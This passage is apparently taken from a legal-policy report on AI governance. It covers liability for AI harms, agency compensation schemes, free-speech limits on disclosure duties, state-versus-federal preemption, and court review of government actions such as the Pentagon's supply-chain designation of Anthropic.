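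This is an ingenious answer to the problem of limited wealth, because it collects the money while the company still has some. But it works only if the same precaution prevents both the small accidents and the disaster. If the company could stop the ten accidents for $20 million by backing up other people's records, it would do that and leave the catastrophic risk in place. Weil would therefore make the award larger the more closely an accident is related to the uninsurable danger, so juries would face a very hard question about how models fail.

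Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If one jury chose 0.1% and another 0.001%, their awards would differ a hundredfold. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that government insure developers against catastrophe and charge a compulsory fee, set by surveying experts, including developers. The experts could be badly wrong too, but every company would face the same estimate and know the fee in advance. Developers would also pay the fee even if no small accident came before the disaster, whereas juries under Weil's proposal would then have nothing to punish.

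American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages are seldom valid if they are ten or more times the compensation. At nine times compensation of $5 million, punitive damages would be $45 million per accident, so ten accidents would add $450 million instead of $1.5 billion. The company would expect to pay $750 million in total and would still refuse the precaution. Supporters of the proposal can cite a 1993 case in which the Court also weighed the harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused, but it is uncertain whether judges would extend that reasoning from a business fraud to a catastrophe that nobody can measure.

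### Letting an agency decide claims

An agency, rather than a court, could hear claims for damages. As Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, agencies already decide many disputes. They can demand documents and publish reasoned decisions that guide other companies. They don't have to wait for someone with a concrete injury to sue, so they can act on a danger spread thinly across millions of people. They can also change course more easily than courts, which generally follow their own precedents.

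In New Zealand, a public body has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974, regardless of fault, and the injured person generally can't sue for compensation. Claimants don't need a lawyer or proof of negligence, so many more people are compensated. But a careless company may pay no more than a careful one unless the scheme adjusts its charges to each company's safety record. A scheme for AI injuries would need to do the same, or developers would have less reason to make their products safer.

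In the United States, the Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission must seek penalties for fraud in court, with a jury. Congress has more freedom when it replaces tort claims with a new compensation scheme, as it did for harbour workers in the 1920s. An AI scheme modelled on workers' compensation would therefore be safer from constitutional challenge than one that let officials try ordinary negligence claims.

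An agency that both regulates developers and decides claims against them has a conflict of interest. If it approved a model's safeguards and the model then hurt someone, it would have to admit its own mistake to rule for the victim. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the agency would probably also answer to a president whom developers can lobby. Courts have neither problem, which is a good reason to use agencies for small, frequent claims and leave claims for serious injuries to juries.

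### Credit for following the rules

A developer that obeys every regulation can usually still lose a negligence suit. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the victim belongs to the group the statute protects and suffered the kind of harm it aims to prevent. Four of the eight suits described in the ChatGPT plaintiffs' motion use this argument. The argument works better for a duty to install a safeguard than for a duty to file a report with the government, because a late report seldom injures anyone directly.

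Legislators could make compliance a complete defence to lawsuits for damages. Scherer and Ball each include a version of this in their certification schemes, as a reward for joining. Developers would gain certainty but lose their reason to fix a danger that the regulator had missed.

Such a defence is most harmful where lawsuits would otherwise give companies a strong incentive to take precautions. Suppose a required safeguard removes half the catastrophic risk in the earlier example. The company's remaining expected liability is $125 million a year, too little to make it buy another $500 million safeguard, so a complete defence would change almost nothing. Now suppose the same company's product injures 1,000 users a year at $1 million each, and half of them win damages. The company expects to pay $500 million a year, and a complete defence would remove that whole incentive to make the product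 safer.

In American medical law, regulatory approval blocks some lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law suits over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a suit over a drug's warning label that the agency had approved. The device statute expressly displaced state requirements, but the drug statute did not. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in an AI statute whether compliance is a defence and for which injuries.

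If legislators want a complete defence, they should limit it to dangers that the developer disclosed and the agency examined. A company that hid a bad test result would then lose its protection.

### Statutory immunity

Immunity goes further than a compliance defence because a company can get it without meeting any safety standard. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has stopped courts from treating online services as the publishers of what other people post. This protection fits chatbots poorly because a chatbot composes its own sentences, though often from what a user has typed.

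Plaintiffs also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In litigation against social media companies in California, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that a jury could consider whether features such as "infinite scroll" had caused harm, even if third parties created the content (Claims Journal, 2025). The suits against AI developers use the same strategy, and courts will have to decide how far a chatbot's design can be separated from what it writes.

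Congress can make it easier or harder to sue AI developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical information. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would have classified AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court.

Besides denying compensation, a broad immunity would end cases before discovery, which may be the only way the public learns what a company knew. Judges would also stop developing the law, so if Congress later repealed the immunity, courts would have to start from the questions they face now.

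The best argument for immunity is that liability might drive a useful product off the market. Congress faced this risk with childhood vaccines in 1986. It restricted suits against the makers but also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by a vaccine. AI developers who want immunity should have to show that liability poses a similar threat to the supply of their products, and accept a similar fund.

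### Who gets a say

Waldron's objection to strong judicial review applies only weakly to damages suits, because a legislature can undo a judge-made duty by ordinary statute. But legislatures often fail to act, so the court's choice still matters. If judges recognise a duty to protect users who are children, developers have to persuade the legislature to remove it, whereas injured people have to persuade the legislature to create the duty if judges refuse. Developers have lobbyists and most victims don't, so the two sides are probably more evenly matched when developers are the ones who have to seek a change in the law. This is a reason for legislators not to block such suits by granting developers immunity early, though it doesn't show that judges would define the duty well.

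Juries bring ordinary citizens into the decision, but only a few of them. Many of the cases against OpenAI are in San Francisco, so jurors from one city may set the damages for injuries from a product that people use all over the world. Their verdict binds only the parties, and other juries can disagree.

Some people who cannot vote for American legislators can still sue AI developers in American courts. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who lived in Lebanon and died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. A Canadian mother has also sued there over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. But these families needed lawyers, and the few organisations that bring most of these cases choose whom to represent. People with small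 losses or weak evidence have little influence on the resulting law, and companies can keep a strong case from becoming a precedent by settling it.

State attorneys general reduce this problem because they can sue on behalf of the public, and voters elect most of them. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, counting an earlier suit by Florida, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. The courts could reach different answers, but each would apply laws that its own state's legislature can amend.

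The remedy also affects how much one plaintiff can decide for other people. The Habibs are asking for damages and for limits on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified its safety. Damages would settle what OpenAI owes one family, but an order restricting access would decide what millions of other families may use without their having taken part in the hearing. That kind of choice belongs to a legislature, or to an agency that must at least invite public comment.

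People who might die in a future catastrophe have no case, since a private plaintiff generally needs an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Unless a public official sues, they have to rely on a statute or regulation to protect them.

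## Deciding how far courts may overturn AI rules

American courts can strike down both statutes and regulations, ending whatever protection they give the public. The damage from a wrong ruling depends on who may sue, how closely judges examine the rule, whether the rule applies during the case, and whether a legislature can respond to the decision.

### Who may sue, and when

Even before a law takes effect, a developer can usually show the injury that a federal lawsuit requires, because it must either spend money on compliance or risk a penalty. Someone who thinks the same law is too weak generally can't sue over it, so courts mostly hear from people who want less regulation.

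Some campaigners want judges to act where legislators haven't. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). The groups can fairly say that Congress has had years to act. But if a judge granted their request, one court would decide how much danger everybody should accept, without a statute to guide it.

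The harder question for developers is when they may sue. If a company sues early, it doesn't have to break a law to find out whether the law is valid, but judges must guess how officials will apply it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent back two challenges to state laws on social media because the lower courts had considered only some of the laws' applications. To strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds, a court must find that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

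That rule favours AI statutes with many separate duties. A developer can still challenge a single duty, and it seems right to allow that challenge early, as long as the court rules only on that duty.

### How closely judges examine a disclosure duty

Much of SB 53 requires developers to write documents and disclose them, so the most promising legal challenge to it is on free speech grounds. The outcome may depend on which test a judge applies. Courts uphold ordinary economic regulation if legislators could have had a rational reason for it. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test.

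Courts can review disclosure requirements under a lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

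The Court narrowed this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The justices voted five to four against applying the *Zauderer* test, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

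Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not require online services to report on their risk of exposing children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In both cases the state was asking companies for opinions on contested subjects.

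Applied to frontier developers, these cases suggest roughly the following prospects:

| Duty | State's prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell officials confidentially that someone stole a model's weights | Very good | The report states a fact, and the public never sees it |
| Publish the results of a named safety test | Good, if experts accept the test | The information is factual and about the company's own product |
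| Publish a safety framework | Uncertain | It mixes facts about procedures with judgements about risk |
| Publish an assessment of whether a model spreads harmful ideas | Poor | "Harmful" is a contested opinion about speech |

Courts could side with either party in the dispute over safety frameworks. A developer can argue that how much catastrophic risk is acceptable is a moral question, and that the state is forcing it to answer in public. The state can reply that it is asking what the company does, and that the company chooses the answer. The state has the better argument. American chemical plants must already file plans that describe their worst possible accident, and people don't generally think of those plans as political speech.

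Close scrutiny is still useful because a government that wanted chatbots to repeat its views could call the requirement a transparency rule, and a lenient court might uphold it. But if courts applied strict scrutiny to every disclosure duty, legislators would have to prove the danger of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which they can't do.

### Interstate commerce and federal law

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade too heavily. Developers can point out that a California rule changes how they build models everywhere.

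The Supreme Court made this argument much weaker in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it controls what people do in other states. Courts can still strike down a law if its burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but judges are badly placed to weigh the cost of a compliance team against a small reduction in the chance of mass deaths. Limiting courts' power here seems better, because Congress can override a state law that damages national trade.

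The other ground for overturning a state AI law is conflict with federal law. A state law gives way if Congress has displaced it, if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals. The president can order government lawyers to sue, but an executive order can't displace a state statute by itself. Until Congress passes a general AI law, a challenger has to find a conflict with an existing federal statute.

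### The challenges so far

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. The attorney general's memo made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the task force was to consult David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, about which laws to challenge. The December 2025 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most burdensome state laws, but National Law Review reports that the department still hadn't finished by about May.

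xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has brought the best-known suits:

| State law | Claims | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data | It takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation and compels speech | A judge refused in March 2026 to block the law during the case |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI systems | It compels speech, regulates conduct outside Colorado, is too vague and violates equal protection | Colorado had repealed the law by July 2026 |
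| Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people | xAI asked a federal court for an injunction | The judge was considering the request in August 2026 |

The California case most resembles a challenge to a frontier safety law, because it concerns what a developer must publish about its own product. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) describes xAI's complaint that the law would give competitors a guide to the company's methods. The judge refused to block the law and found that xAI had described its datasets too generally to show that they contained trade secrets.

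The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law two weeks after the company filed it. Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* quotes a department official calling this the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports the department's argument that the law required companies to guard against unintended discrimination while permitting discrimination that increased diversity.

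Colorado repealed the statute soon afterwards (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law, so these claims will probably produce no precedent. The lawsuit may not have caused the repeal, because the state had already delayed the law once and a working group set up by the governor had published a proposed amendment on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026).

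The department also supported xAI in Minnesota, but only by filing a statement of its views, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. In *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, Constantin (2026) expected a decision soon after August.

No court appears to have ruled on a frontier safety statute such as SB 53 or New York's law by the end of November 2026. Colorado's law concerns discrimination and Minnesota's concerns sexual images, so even final rulings on them would not settle the main questions about safety frameworks and incident reports.

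### Whether a rule applies during the case

A constitutional case can take years, so a temporary order may matter more than the final judgment. Judge Richard Posner reduced the decision to a formula in 1986. Let P be the chance that the plaintiff will win, Hₚ the irreparable harm it will suffer if the court lets the rule apply in the meantime, and H_d the irreparable harm to the other side if the court suspends it. The court should suspend the rule if

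P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d.

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of defeating a testing law. Obeying it would cost the company $2 million a month that it could never recover, while suspending it would expose the public to an expected $5 million of harm a month. The left side is 0.6 × 2, or $1.2 million, and the right side is 0.4 × 5, or $2 million. The law should therefore stay in force even though the developer will probably win. It would need a chance above 5/7, about 71%, to justify a suspension. (Posner's formula counts harm to the public on the same scale as harm to the parties, which is easier to do on paper than in a courtroom.)

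In free-speech cases, American judges treat even a brief loss of constitutional rights as irreparable harm, so a company that will probably win usually also gets the rule suspended while the case continues. That makes sense for a political protester, but less for a developer that has to report the theft of its model weights. The argument for suspension is stronger when a rule would force a developer to publish trade secrets, because disclosure can't be undone. Even then, a court could suspend publication and still require the developer to send the same information to officials in confidence.

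The Supreme Court also limited the reach of temporary orders in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), holding that federal judges generally may not block a policy from applying to people who are not parties to the case. One developer might therefore win a temporary exemption from a safety law while its rivals still had to comply, which would give an advantage to whichever company sued first.

Courts can send a defective agency decision back for correction without cancelling it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption cancellation would cause. It notes that another court left the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company" in place while officials corrected their procedure. Courts should do the same when an agency has written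 a sound testing rule but forgotten to answer an important comment. If the statute never gave the agency the power to make the rule, the court should cancel it, because there is nothing to correct.

### Who has the last word

Britain, Canada and New Zealand each let a legislature answer a court's ruling on rights, in different ways.

British judges had made 44 declarations of incompatibility by July 2021, according to the government's own count:

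| What happened after the declaration | Number |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned it | 10 |
| Parliament had already changed the law | 5 |
| Ministers used the fast-track procedure | 8 |
| Parliament or ministers passed other legislation | 15 |
| Something else, or no final answer yet | 6 |

Of the 34 declarations that survived appeal, 28 concerned laws that Parliament or ministers had changed or went on to change. This good record overstates what a declaration achieves alone, because someone who wins one and gets no remedy can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the United Kingdom under a treaty. British judges must also interpret statutes to fit human rights wherever possible. In 2004 the country's highest court used this duty to give same-sex partners the tenancy rights that a statute had given to people living as "wife or husband". Judges can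 usually strike down a minister's regulations, so courts would have more power over a British AI regime that left its important duties to regulations than over one that put them in an Act.

New Zealand's government faces less outside pressure. Since 2022 it has had to respond formally within six months when a court declares a statute inconsistent with the Bill of Rights, but it doesn't have to agree with the court. That year the Supreme Court declared that the voting age of 18 discriminated against 16- and 17-year-olds. Ministers introduced a bill to lower it for local elections only, and a new government withdrew the bill in 2024.

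Canadian legislatures can use the notwithstanding clause to shield a law from many rights challenges for five years at a time. Provinces other than Quebec once rarely used it, but they now use it more often. Alberta invoked it in October 2025 to order striking teachers back to work and again in December to protect three laws affecting transgender people.

Canadian courts are now deciding whether they can still rule on rights violations when a legislature uses the notwithstanding clause. Saskatchewan's highest court held in August 2025 that a judge may declare that a law protected by the clause violates rights, even though the law stays in force. The Supreme Court of Canada heard arguments on the clause in January 2026, in the case about Quebec's ban on religious symbols. If judges may make such declarations, Canada's system will look much like Britain's whenever a province uses the clause.

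Canada's notwithstanding clause doesn't cover the right to vote. In 2021 Ontario used the clause to restore limits on political advertising by outside groups after a judge had struck them down. In 2025 the Supreme Court struck them down again, five to four, this time because they interfered with voters' right to an informed choice. A legislature with the last word on most AI rules could still be subject to this kind of limit. It might be allowed to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to make their chatbots refuse to discuss opposition parties.

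Under weak review, a court can declare that a law violates rights but cannot strike it down. This seems to suit AI safety laws better than laws affecting prisoners, because a developer that won a declaration could lobby legislators to change the law more easily than prisoners could. Letting courts strike down laws would mainly help the developer's users, for instance if a government forced the company to hand over dissidents' conversations.

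The United States can't adopt weak review by ordinary statute, but its judges can delay a ruling's effect to give Congress time to respond. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the powers of the new bankruptcy courts were unconstitutional, but delayed the effect of its decision for several months so that Congress could fix them. Congress missed the deadline, and the courts had to improvise until 1984. If a court struck down a duty in an AI safety law, a similar delay would be safer than ending the duty immediately, even if Congress failed to act in time.

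### Full review of fines in Europe

Judges can have much wider powers over a penalty without having the last word on the law. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them even if the Commission's figure was reasonable.

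For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the Commission fined it €400 million and the judges thought €250 million fitted the offence, they could set the fine at that amount instead. EU judges have similar powers in competition cases, and in 2022 they cut a €4.34 billion fine on Google to €4.125 billion.

Full review of fines is a strong power, but it takes little power from voters. A fine is a decision about one company's conduct, and the legislature still sets the maximum. Full review also gives some protection against an official who wants to make an example of a critic. However, it can be slow, and the Google decision came four years after the fine. EU judges can also annul EU legislation that violates fundamental rights, and that power is open to Waldron's objection in a way that the review of fines is not.

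### Two rulings on one blacklist

Waldron's objection doesn't apply when courts review executive action either. But a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how hard such review can be.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In late February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases.

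In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly argues over its contract. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given it no chance to reply. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

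The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government produced nothing to contradict this. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. She issued a permanent injunction but left the department free to stop buying Claude.

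The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but thought that this statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic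 as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks one of the two designations. The other remains in force and bars Claude from Defense Department work, including contractors' work for the department, but not from other government work.

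The department can stop buying Claude without any designation, but it has a real interest in one because it might still receive Claude inside its contractors' products. Judges also have good reason to hesitate before telling a military which software to trust. But if an openly stated safety restriction counts as a supply-chain risk, any developer that limits how officials may use its models can expect the same treatment. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former national security officials argued that this would discourage companies from adopting safeguards.

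Henderson's reading seems better for a power this severe. The most worrying part of the majority's decision is its acceptance that motive doesn't matter, because an official who wants to punish a critic can nearly always find something about the critic's product that might go wrong. If the majority has read the statute correctly, Congress can amend it, although a president who likes the power would probably veto the change.

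### Reviewing an order to halt a model

An order to stop running a dangerous model would need faster review than Anthropic got. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to decline to suspend the designation temporarily and 200 days to decide the case. If the model had been earning $50 million a day, a mistaken order would cost its developer $1.5 billion over 30 days and $10 billion over 200.

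If a model is already helping people attack hospitals, officials can't wait a month for a judge's permission to act. The federal proposals differ on whether the Commerce Department should have to ask a judge first. It would be better to let this depend on how urgent the danger is. If nobody is using the model yet, a judge should decide first, because a few days' wait usually does the public little harm. If the model is already causing serious harm, the official should act first and go to court immediately afterwards.

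An emergency order could then work like this:

1. Before issuing it, the official writes down the evidence, the danger and why a milder step wouldn't do.
2. The developer gets the order and the reasons together, with a confidential version for its lawyers if some of the evidence is secret.
3. A judge hears both sides within three days.
4. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. American courts already use this limit for emergency orders that they issue without hearing the other side.
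5. To get a longer extension, the government has to produce test results that an independent expert has checked.

The first step responds to a complaint in both Anthropic cases that officials decided first and found their reasons later. Lin accepted that real urgency can excuse a lack of notice, as when a terrorist group could move its money before officials froze it, but citing "national security" was not enough by itself. Officials could often meet her standard by giving a few hours' warning before a halt order, enough time for an engineer to point out that they have misunderstood the system.

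Judges should examine some parts of the order more closely than others. Even in a hurry, courts can judge well whether the statute authorises the order, whether the evidence existed beforehand and whether the official was punishing criticism. It is harder for them to judge whether the model would help someone build a weapon. On the third day, a judge should accept an official's reasonable prediction about that, because nobody has had time to repeat the tests. By the thirtieth day there has been time, so the government should have to support its prediction with evidence.

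The judge needs to be able to change the order as well as end it. If the danger comes from one capability, the developer might be able to disable that capability and keep the rest of the model running.

### Drafting for a wrong ruling

Legislators can limit how much of a law is lost when judges make a mistake. The simplest protection is a *severability clause*, in which legislators tell judges to leave the rest of a statute in force if they strike down one part. Suppose a statute has five duties, each with an independent 10% chance of being unconstitutional. If one unconstitutional duty voids the whole law, the law has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of surviving. With severability, an average of 4.5 of the five duties survive. The clause works only if the duties can operate separately, so a penalty for failing to follow a safety framework shouldn't depend on the developer having published the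 framework.

A statute can also specify what replaces a duty that a court strikes down. When Congress passed a deficit-control law in 1985, it expected a legal challenge to the role of the official who would order spending cuts. It therefore included a second procedure for Congress to make the cuts itself, which took effect when the Supreme Court struck down the first in 1986. An AI law could likewise require developers to file their safety frameworks confidentially with the regulator if a court blocks a requirement to publish them.

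Congress can also speed up appeals. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit and gave the companies 165 days to file them. The Supreme Court upheld the law less than nine months after the president signed it. Fast appeals help when a lower court makes a mistake, but not when the Supreme Court does. Its first child-labour ruling, *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, took 23 years to undo. State legislatures have less control, since developers can usually bring constitutional claims in federal court, where a state can't set the timetable.

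A legislature's findings of fact give judges something to defer to. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, relying heavily on evidence Congress had collected. In 2011 it struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. According to Baker Botts, xAI's complaint against Colorado emphasized the legislature's failure to make findings. Legislators can't document an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, but they can record test results, near misses and developers' own statements about the danger. They should also explain how each duty would help, because a court can accept that a risk is serious and still find no connection between the risk and the duty.

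Disclosure duties are safest from legal challenge when they require facts. "List the tests you ran for biological weapons knowledge, and the results" is much easier to defend than "explain whether your model is socially responsible". Sending sensitive details only to officials makes the duty safer still, but the public then can't catch a regulator who ignores them. A reasonable compromise is to require a full confidential report and a short public summary of the events, dates and tests. The statute should make the summary a separate duty, so that a court can strike it down without affecting the report.

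## Choosing between state and national rules

In a federal country, either a state legislature or the national one can write the rules for frontier developers. Congress can limit what the states do through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal *floor* displaces only weaker state rules, while a *ceiling* displaces stricter ones too. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident:

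| State's own deadline | Deadline under a federal floor | Deadline under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| None | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A federal floor is harder to apply when laws differ in several ways. If the federal rule gives developers 72 hours to report any incident, a state might give them 48 hours but cover only incidents that injure someone. The state law would be stricter on time and weaker on coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the Commerce Department decided, a president who disliked state AI laws could use the test to remove them. A court would be safer, especially if Congress told it to compare the laws one duty at a time. Developers would then have 48 hours to report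 an injury and 72 hours to report anything else.

### Whose votes should count

A dangerous model threatens people in every state, so a national rule seems better at giving them equal influence. California has about 12% of the country's population. If two-thirds of Californians support a strict rule, and developers follow it everywhere because they don't want to build a separate model for one state, about 8% of Americans have decided for the rest. Someone in Ohio who uses the same model can't vote for the legislators who passed the rule. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its frontier law matters across the country and abroad.

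Her complaint is stronger against some rules than others. A duty to send incident reports to Sacramento places almost no burden on an Ohioan and may protect her, but a limit on how fast companies develop new models would affect everyone who wants or fears those models. Governor Newsom's recommendations, released on 18 November 2026, include both. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and let it cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI model designs its successor without human input. California has a good claim to require the reports, but a much weaker claim to set the cap for the whole country.

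A ceiling also reduces political equality, because it stops a state's majority from protecting itself even when that would burden nobody else. Congress represents the national majority imperfectly, since 41 senators from small states can block a bill. Opponents of a strict state law need 60 Senate votes to displace it under a floor, while supporters of a stricter rule need those 60 votes under a ceiling. If Congress passes nothing and California's voters can't decide, the developers' directors will decide instead of the national electorate.

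### People who cannot vote in either

Even a U.S. national election leaves out most of the people a dangerous model could kill, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Some philosophers hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle is extremely demanding. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so the principle has to include everyone any available option might affect, which is nearly everybody on nearly every question.

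Robert Nozick attacked the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer changes all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. A narrower principle gives a say only to the people whom a law binds or coerces. On this view, a farmer in Kenya has no claim to vote on an American safety statute, however much danger it leaves her in, because the statute binds developers and not her.

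Nozick's example is convincing because the woman has a right to choose her husband and the suitors have no right to be chosen. A developer has no comparable right to expose strangers to a risk of mass death, so people abroad have a strong claim to protection, though not necessarily to a vote in American elections. Legislators can meet part of that claim by counting foreign deaths equally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, does so on its face, since it defines a catastrophe partly as death or serious injury to more than 50 "people", wherever they live. But it excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, which could include military operations overseas.

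Other countries can also set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the European Union does. These conditions protect their citizens from faulty products, but not from a pathogen that someone in another country designed with a model. They depend on treaties or American law for protection from that danger, and a federal ceiling on state rules leaves fewer American legislatures able to act.

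### From a moratorium to a floor

The first federal proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. House Republicans added it in 2025 to a budget bill that the Senate could pass without 60 votes. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Broadband Breakfast reports.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created the task force that challenges them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that federal law already overrides statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override such statutes, Broadband Breakfast reports.

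Political pressure worked faster. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

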